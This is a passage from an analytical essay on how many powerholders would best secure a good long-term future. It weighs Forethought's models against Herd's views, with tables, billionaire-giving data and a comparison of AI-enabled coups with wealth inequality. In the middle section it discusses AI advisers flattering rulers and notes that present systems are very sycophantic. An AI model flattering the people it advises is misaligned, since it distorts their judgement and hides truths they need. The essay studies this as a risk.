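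Herd could therefore be right about the 90–99% even if expected value on a linear view is tiny. For example, suppose 95% of rulers would bring about a future that is good by his standard, but only one in 100 of those futures would be near-best and the rest would be worth almost nothing on a linear view. Expected value would then be just under 1% of a near-best future's value. Herd acknowledges this gap in a footnote to his longer essay, where he says that a ruler giving "only" a large portion of resources to widely shared goods might be a moral tragedy compared with the best outcomes, but would still be an enormous victory compared with failure.

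The choice of standard also changes how much the risk of a cruel ruler matters. Suppose the other 5% of rulers fill the universe with suffering. If every future that Herd calls good counts as a full success, the suffering would have to be 19 times as bad as a success is good to cancel out the benefits (0.95 = 0.05 × 19). On the linear standard, if successes average only 1% of achievable value, suffering a fifth as bad as the best future is good would be enough.

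Herd expects that most people, after long reflection, would come to hold roughly utilitarian views about others while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. If most rulers ended up with the right values, p would be above 1 in 4, the top of Forethought's range for bodhisattvas, and there would be much less to gain from adding powerholders. One commenter calls Herd's prediction far too specific and compares him to a Christian who can't imagine that anyone would choose a future without God and never change their mind.

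### Would powerholders improve one another's values?

In Herd's account, the ruler improves through safety and good advice. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers whether powerholders might improve by arguing with each other, and suggests two ways that having more of them could help.

First, powerholders would meet equals who disagree with them. Everyone around a dictator depends on his favour, so few people will argue forcefully against his values. A powerholder can't dismiss an equal so easily. Forethought expects most of this gain to come from going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100. The gain also depends on how much their outlooks differ, so a joint coup by an AI laboratory and government officials might produce better reflection than a coup by either group alone.

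But rivalry may also make powerholders' values worse. Herd argues that competition makes people defensive and leads them to believe whatever serves their side, so ten rival rulers might reflect less well than one secure ruler. He thinks a small cooperative group controlling a single AI would probably be safer than one person, because no exceptionally bad member would have full control. If Herd and Forethought are both right, powerholders reflect best when they can challenge each other's values without threatening each other's safety. Whether they can do so depends at least as much on their institutions as on how many of them there are.

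Second, a larger group is more likely to include someone who will argue for a rare but important moral view. Perhaps nearly everyone believes that only conscious experience matters, while a few people recognise a different kind of good. One of them could use AI workers to develop the strongest version of the view and persuade other powerholders, who might have accepted it earlier if they had known about it.

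Very rare champions may not be necessary, because a single "superreflector" could find everything they would have contributed. Forethought uses this term for a powerholder who tells their AI systems to build the best case for every known set of values, invent millions of new sets, and look for insights that the powerholder and others would accept. It guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this, so it expects extra powerholders to improve reflection until there are about 10,000 of them.

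If a fraction r of people are superreflectors, the chance of having at least one among N powerholders is 1 − (1 − r)^N. The last column below averages over Forethought's range, with each factor of ten equally likely. (The figures are calculations from these guesses.)

| N | r = 1 in 10 | r = 1 in 1,000 | r = 1 in 10,000 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 1% |
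| 10 | 65% | 1% | 0.1% | 12% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 10% | 1% | 42% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 10% | 74% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% | 97% |

These figures give only the chance that at least one powerholder looks for the right values, and she would still have to persuade the others. If one of 10,000 equal powerholders discovers the right values and convinces nobody, the share of resources controlled by people with those values rises by 0.01 percentage points. If she convinces a fifth of the others, it rises by about 20 percentage points. Superreflectors could also be rarer among people who fight their way to power. If such people are a tenth as likely to be this curious, a group of them would have to be roughly ten times as large to have the same chance of including a superreflector.

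AI advisers could weaken this argument or make it more important. Suppose first that they flatter the people they advise. A dictator would then hear only agreement from both human and AI advisers, so having even a few equals who argued back would be very valuable. But those equals would have flattering AI advisers too, which might leave them with little patience for each other's criticism.

People disagree about whether AI systems would flatter a ruler. cousin_it expects rulers to insist on flattery and notes that the US government has demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict how the government uses it. But that demand was about what the AI would refuse to do, and a ruler could want an AI that obeys every order and still tells him the truth. Herd admits that present systems are very sycophantic but thinks a superintelligent AI would have to separate truth from wishful thinking to plan and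 invent as well as it would. A ruler could ask it to soften its criticism, but he would remember having asked. Herd's argument is more convincing about facts than about morals. An AI would have to judge an enemy's army accurately to give good military advice, but it could do that without ever mentioning its ruler's cruelty. Herd himself expects leaders to gather human sycophants, whom an objective AI would only partly counteract.

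If advisers are honest about morals too, and rulers consult them, N matters much less for reflection. A single ruler could hear the best objections to his values without having equals, and could order the search that a superreflector would carry out. He might not want to, though, and a larger N makes it more likely that at least one powerholder would. Honest advice can also steer all powerholders toward the same values. One commenter on the debate observes that an AI could truthfully tell a ruler that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity, or an ideology the AI had designed. If 10,000 powerholders all relied on copies of one system, they might come to share its outlook, which would reduce their moral diversity even though N stayed the same.

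Powerholders may also avoid one another. Forethought notes that the benefit of having equals disappears if they retreat into bubbles of dependent friends and sycophantic AI systems. Avoidance may become easier as the number of powerholders grows. Ten powerholders who share one planet would have to deal with each other, but anyone among a million could find hundreds who already agreed with her and ignore the rest. Once they settled different galaxies, argument would become almost impossible. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a reply from there would take at least five million years. If powerholders can improve each other's values, they would have to do so mostly before they leave.

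## How many powerholders would be best, and how firm is the figure?

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought estimates that between 10,000 and a million powerholders would be best for reaching a near-best future, provided they differ from each other about as much as two randomly selected living people. This range combines the results of several models and isn't the output of any single calculation. Extra powerholders stop adding value at about a million in the auction model and the model of moral public goods, and at about 10,000 in the model of how people refine their values. When Forethought adds destroyers to the auction model, expected value peaks at about 10,000.

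Destroyers are the only consideration that produces a peak, a number beyond which more powerholders make the future worse. Forethought gives them less weight than the other considerations because it doubts that one person could destroy everything. Without destroyers, the score plateaus, and eight billion powerholders do as well as a million. The top of the range is therefore a guess at how many are enough rather than a maximum.

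### Three guesses behind one rate

The auction model depends mainly on p, the share of people who are bodhisattvas. Forethought gets its range for p by multiplying three guesses. It supposes that 0.1–50% of people are strongly committed to using most of their resources to do the most good as they see it. Of those people, 10–50% would reflect on their values in the right way, and 1–100% of that smaller group would start from the right moral intuitions. The lowest figures multiply to 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in a million, which is about 8,000 of today's population. The highest multiply to 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 1 in 4.

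The third guess is the hardest to check, and *Convergence and Compromise* gives reasons to think that even 1% could be too high. If no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, the right values are the ones that the person judging the future would reach on reflection. Other people would then have to reach the same values from different starting points. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians would need to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought says that relying on shared human preferences to produce this agreement is like relying on two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. It also describes reflection as a partly random walk, in which people who start from the same place drift further apart the longer they walk. People who agree now may do so only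 because none of them has reflected for long.

If there are moral facts, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth might seem so alien that they wouldn't want to act on it. That would lower the first factor instead of the third.

The number of powerholders makes a large difference only if the right values are rare but not vanishingly rare. If p, the share with the right values, and q, the share who are rivals, were both 1 in 4, ten powerholders would already achieve almost the full 50%. If both were one in a trillion, even eight billion powerholders would achieve little.

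### Why returns look logarithmic

Forethought finds "logarithmic returns" up to about a million powerholders, meaning each tenfold increase in N adds roughly the same amount of value. We wouldn't see this pattern if we knew p, because most of the gain would then fall within a narrower range of N. With p and q both at 1 in 10,000, as in the earlier example, most of the gain comes between a thousand and 100,000 powerholders. Other rates shift the curve without changing its shape, so if both were 1 in 100, most of the gain would come between ten and a thousand.

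The steady gain comes from averaging over many possible rates. The range from 1 in a million to 1 in 4 covers about 5.4 factors of ten, so if each factor of ten is equally likely to contain the true rate, each has a probability of about 18.5%. Each tenfold increase in N then takes the world past the steep part of the curve for another 18.5% of the possible rates. Passing that part adds 50 percentage points, so the average rises by about 9 points. But there is only one true rate, and whatever it is, most tenfold increases in N would achieve very little.

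The next table shows how expected value changes with different assumptions about p and q. Unless a source is named, these figures and later ones in this discussion are calculated from the models' assumptions. The first two columns of results set q equal to p. The first spreads belief evenly over factors of ten, while the second spreads it evenly over each of the three guesses before multiplying them. The third draws p and q separately from the full range. The fourth fixes q at 10%, the rate that *Convergence and Compromise* implies.

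| N | Even spread, q = p | Three separate guesses, q = p | Separate p and q | q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.4% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 9% | 3% | 12% | 9% |
| 100 | 18% | 13% | 26% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 27% | 29% | 37% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 43% | 45% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 45% | 49% | 49% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| N needed for 90% of the plateau | 98,000 | 17,000 | 11,000 | 13 |

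In the second column, p can be as low as 1 in a million only if all three guesses are at their lowest. The chance that p is below 1 in 100,000 is therefore about 4%, down from 18.5% in the first column, so fewer powerholders are needed. In the third column, either type may turn out to be common, and the curve levels off as soon as one of them is almost certain to be present.

The plateau can also move to a higher number of powerholders. If p could be as low as one in a billion, with q equal to p and belief again spread evenly, a million powerholders would achieve only 35%, and expected value would keep rising until there were about a billion. Forethought's figure of a million comes directly from the lowest rate it considered.

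The same is true of moral public goods. For a given weight m on the shared good, a deal becomes possible at 1/m powerholders. Returns are logarithmic only because Forethought spreads its belief about m evenly, on a log scale, between one in a million and 1. If the range were instead one in a billion to one in a thousand, a thousand powerholders would have no chance of a deal, a million would have a 50% chance, and it would take a billion to make one certain.

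Forethought's range for destroyers, 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000, implies a 9% chance that 10,000 powerholders include at least one. The chance rises to 31% for 100,000 and 56% for a million. If we combine these chances with the first column of the table, expected value peaks at 34% with about 20,000 powerholders, close to Forethought's own figure. But the peak is very flat, with expected value at 32% for 4,000 powerholders and 31% for 100,000. Even if every input were right, the exact number within that range would hardly matter.

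### What present-day behaviour can tell us

Data on giving bear most directly on the first of the three guesses, the share of people strongly committed to doing good with most of their resources. Forethought estimates that billionaires give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of the income their wealth could earn, but it infers this from the giving of a wider group. People with more than $30 million gave away an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires own about a quarter of that group's wealth, so they would have given $40–50 billion if they gave in proportion to their wealth. This assumes that the very richest people do give in proportion, which is part of what we want to know.

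Their wealth has also grown since then. City AM's *Forbes 40th Annual World's Billionaires List* (2026) puts it at $20.1 trillion, up from $16.1 trillion a year earlier. A 5% return on that would be about $1 trillion, so their giving would have to double to reach 10% of the return.

Forbes' *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva* (2026) has more direct evidence about the 400 richest Americans. Over their lifetimes they have given away at least $366 billion, or 4.4% of their wealth. In the past year their fortunes grew by $1.4 trillion while their recorded lifetime giving grew by $47 billion. More than 40% of them have given away less than 1%, and only 13 have given at least 20%. The investor George Soros has given the largest share, 74%.

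Between 1 and 13 people on the list have therefore given away more than half of their fortune, or 0.25% to about 3% of the group. That is inside Forethought's range of 0.1–50% but far from the top. The figure may be too low, because Forbes counts only money that charities have received, leaving out pledges and money still held in foundations. Warren Buffett, for example, has promised more than 99% of his fortune but has so far given 33.5%. Anyone who gives away enough also drops off the list. On the other hand, someone who gives away most of their fortune is a bodhisattva only if they also look for whatever does the most good, and find it.

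The link between wealth and generosity is just as unclear. The 400 richest Americans had given away 5% of their wealth in 2024 and 4.6% in 2025, but the drop may only mean that share prices rose faster than people decided what to do with the money. Forethought finds very little correlation between how rich people are and the share they give, and thinks it might even be negative within rich countries. Customs may matter more. *Self-made multimillionaire says Canadians ‘give no money away’ compared with Americans* (Fore, 2026) reports that Americans have historically given at more than twice the rate of Canadians. If two rich neighbouring countries differ this much, the rate in either could be a poor guide to how much people who own galaxies would give.

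How people respond to learning about charities' effectiveness may be more informative. Forethought notes that people very rarely give a larger share of their income after learning that some charities do far more good per dollar than they had thought. A bodhisattva would give more, so this suggests that bodhisattvas are rare. But we can't infer from it what people would do if they had advisers who could explain the best opportunities in detail and nothing left to buy for themselves.

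Present donations are even weaker evidence about m. Someone who values a shared good a thousandth as much as private spending gives nothing when acting alone, and so does someone who values it a billionth as much. We can't tell these two people apart by their donations, even though the first would need only a thousand partners for a deal and the second a billion. Votes on taxes for foreign aid or animal welfare would be better evidence, because each voter knows that everyone else will pay too.

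The closest figure for destroyers is Herd's guess that under 1% of people are sadistic towards most other beings. If the rate were exactly 1% and all destroyers were sadists, Forethought's range would mean that between 1 in 100 and 1 in a million sadists would destroy everything if they could. Nobody has ever had that power, so its never having been used isn't evidence either way. Destroyers also needn't be sadists, so even a perfect survey of malevolence would leave the destroyer rate very uncertain.

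### Ten thousand people with twenty outlooks

Real powerholders would probably differ less from each other than the strangers in Forethought's estimate. Suppose that 10,000 powerholders have only 20 outlooks, each shared by 500 people, and that people with the same outlook end up with the same values. That leaves only 20 independent chances of getting a bodhisattva. With p and q at 1 in 10,000, expected value falls from 43% to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9998²⁰), or 0.2%. If we average over the whole range of p, as in the first column of the table, expected value falls from 37% to 12%. This fall is smaller because the right values might be common enough for one of the 20 outlooks to include them.

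Similarity can reduce the danger from destroyers for the same reason. If the destroyer rate is 1 in 10,000, a group of 10,000 strangers has a 63% chance of including one. If the wish to destroy depends entirely on outlook, a group with only 20 distinct outlooks has a 0.2% chance. But one person might want to destroy despite having an otherwise ordinary outlook, so similarity probably reduces the benefits of a large N more reliably than it reduces the risk.

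Forethought's range therefore makes more sense as a number of independent outlooks. If 500 people shared each one, 10,000 outlooks would require five million powerholders.

Shared outlooks also affect whether moral public goods get funded. Each of the 20 outlooks has a twentieth of the power. By the rule that applied to nations, its holders would therefore fund a universally valued good only if they valued it more than a twentieth as much as their group's own good.

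Owners of capital aren't a random sample of humanity either, though Forethought expects similarity to be a milder problem among them. For example, about 86% of American billionaires are men, according to Forbes data in Fortune (2026), but that is weak evidence of how many moral outlooks they have.

### Reasons to want more than a million

Forethought thinks the best number of powerholders is probably higher than its models suggest, because the models leave out fairness, legitimacy, the tendency of coups to favour bad rulers, and the possibility that value has diminishing returns.

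These reasons don't all support going beyond a million. Suppose that p and q are 1 in 10,000 and that value is the square root of the bodhisattvas' share of distant resources. Expected value would then be 51% with 10,000 powerholders, 70% with 100,000 and 71% with a very large number. If value were linear in that share, the figures would be 43%, 50% and 50%. Diminishing returns make the step from 10,000 to 100,000 more valuable, but expected value still levels off at about the same number of powerholders. Coups tend to favour bad rulers, which is a strong reason to avoid a junta, but we can't infer from this whether eight billion powerholders are better than a million.

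In the models, the only reason to exclude anyone is the risk from destroyers, so even a slight concern for fairness would favour including everybody unless one person really could destroy everything. Altrata (2026), a company that collects data on wealthy people, counts 556,850 people with more than $30 million. If they held all power, the number of powerholders, N, would be within Forethought's range, but about 14,000 people would be excluded for each one who had a say. Few people would accept that as the best distribution of power.

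### Are coups worse than rising inequality?

Forethought concludes that preventing AI-enabled coups by small groups is particularly important compared with preventing more diffuse concentrations of power, such as rising wealth inequality. It reasons that a coup might leave ten powerholders, while inequality would probably leave thousands or more, and that most of the value in its models comes from the first several tenfold increases in the number of powerholders.

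We can test this with the number of rich people today. City AM reports that there are 3,428 billionaires, and Fore reports that the richest 56,000 people own more than the poorest four billion combined. The table shows the expected value in the auction model if each group alone held all power, with q equal to p.

| Who holds power | Even spread of rates | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
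| 10 coup plotters | 9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 3,428 billionaires | 32% | 25% | 0.3% |
| The richest 56,000 people | 43% | 50% | 5% |
| 556,850 people with over $30 million | 49% | 50% | 34% |
| Eight billion people | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first column of results supports Forethought's view. Compared with power shared by everyone, the coup loses 41 percentage points, rule by billionaires loses 18, and rule by everyone with over $30 million loses less than one. Rule by billionaires would have to be more than twice as likely as the coup to be as serious a danger. If the ten plotters were colleagues with only two outlooks between them, the coup would lose about 46 points.

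The conclusion is much weaker if bodhisattvas are very rare. With p at 1 in a million, 3,428 billionaires do almost as badly as ten plotters, so preventing extreme wealth inequality would be about as valuable as preventing an equally likely coup. The conclusion is also weaker if rivals are common. With q fixed at 10%, ten powerholders achieve 9% and eight billion achieve 10%, so a coup by ten randomly chosen people would lose very little value by this measure. The case against the coup would then depend on what kind of people carry out coups, on fairness, and on moral public goods.

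Accounting for moral public goods makes inequality look worse. With Forethought's range for m, 3,428 equal owners have a 59% chance of being able to make a deal, compared with 17% for ten plotters. If m lies between one in a billion and one in a thousand, the chances fall to 9% for the owners and zero for the plotters, so both groups would lose nearly all the benefit that eight billion coordinated people could get.

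Real fortunes are also far from equal. Fortune (2026) reports Altrata's count of just under 3,800 billionaires, 29 of whom hold 27.2% of the group's $15.1 trillion. Even if wealth were equal among those 29 and equal among the rest, the sum of squared shares would be 0.272²/29 + 0.728²/3,771, or about 0.0027. The group is therefore equivalent to at most about 370 equal owners. The eight largest fortunes in the Forbes ranking (Scripps News, 2026) imply nearly the same limit.

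In the auction model, this inequality doesn't reduce expected value. If values are independent of wealth, the richest bidder for distant galaxies is as likely to be a bodhisattva as the poorest, so bodhisattvas still have p/(p + q) of the bidders' money on average. Expected value depends instead on how many people can bid. But inequality does make deals over shared goods harder. Suppose billionaires owned everything and valued a shared good a thousandth as much as private spending. Anyone with more than a thousandth of the total, or about $15 billion, would refuse a deal in which everyone gave everything. The 29 richest each have over $50 billion, so at least 27% of resources would stay out of the deal.

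Rising inequality needn't take away people's votes, which supports Forethought's conclusion. As long as elected governments can still tax the rich, far more people have a say than own large fortunes, whereas a successful coup ends that immediately. But wealth might keep concentrating until it has fewer than thousands of owners, which would weaken the conclusion. City AM reports that Elon Musk's fortune grew by half a trillion dollars in a year to $839 billion. If his wealth and that of all other billionaires kept growing at that year's rates, he would own more than the rest of them combined in under five years. One exceptional year is a poor basis for a forecast, but if AI let the fastest-growing fortune keep outgrowing the others, inequality could eventually leave as few powerholders as a coup.
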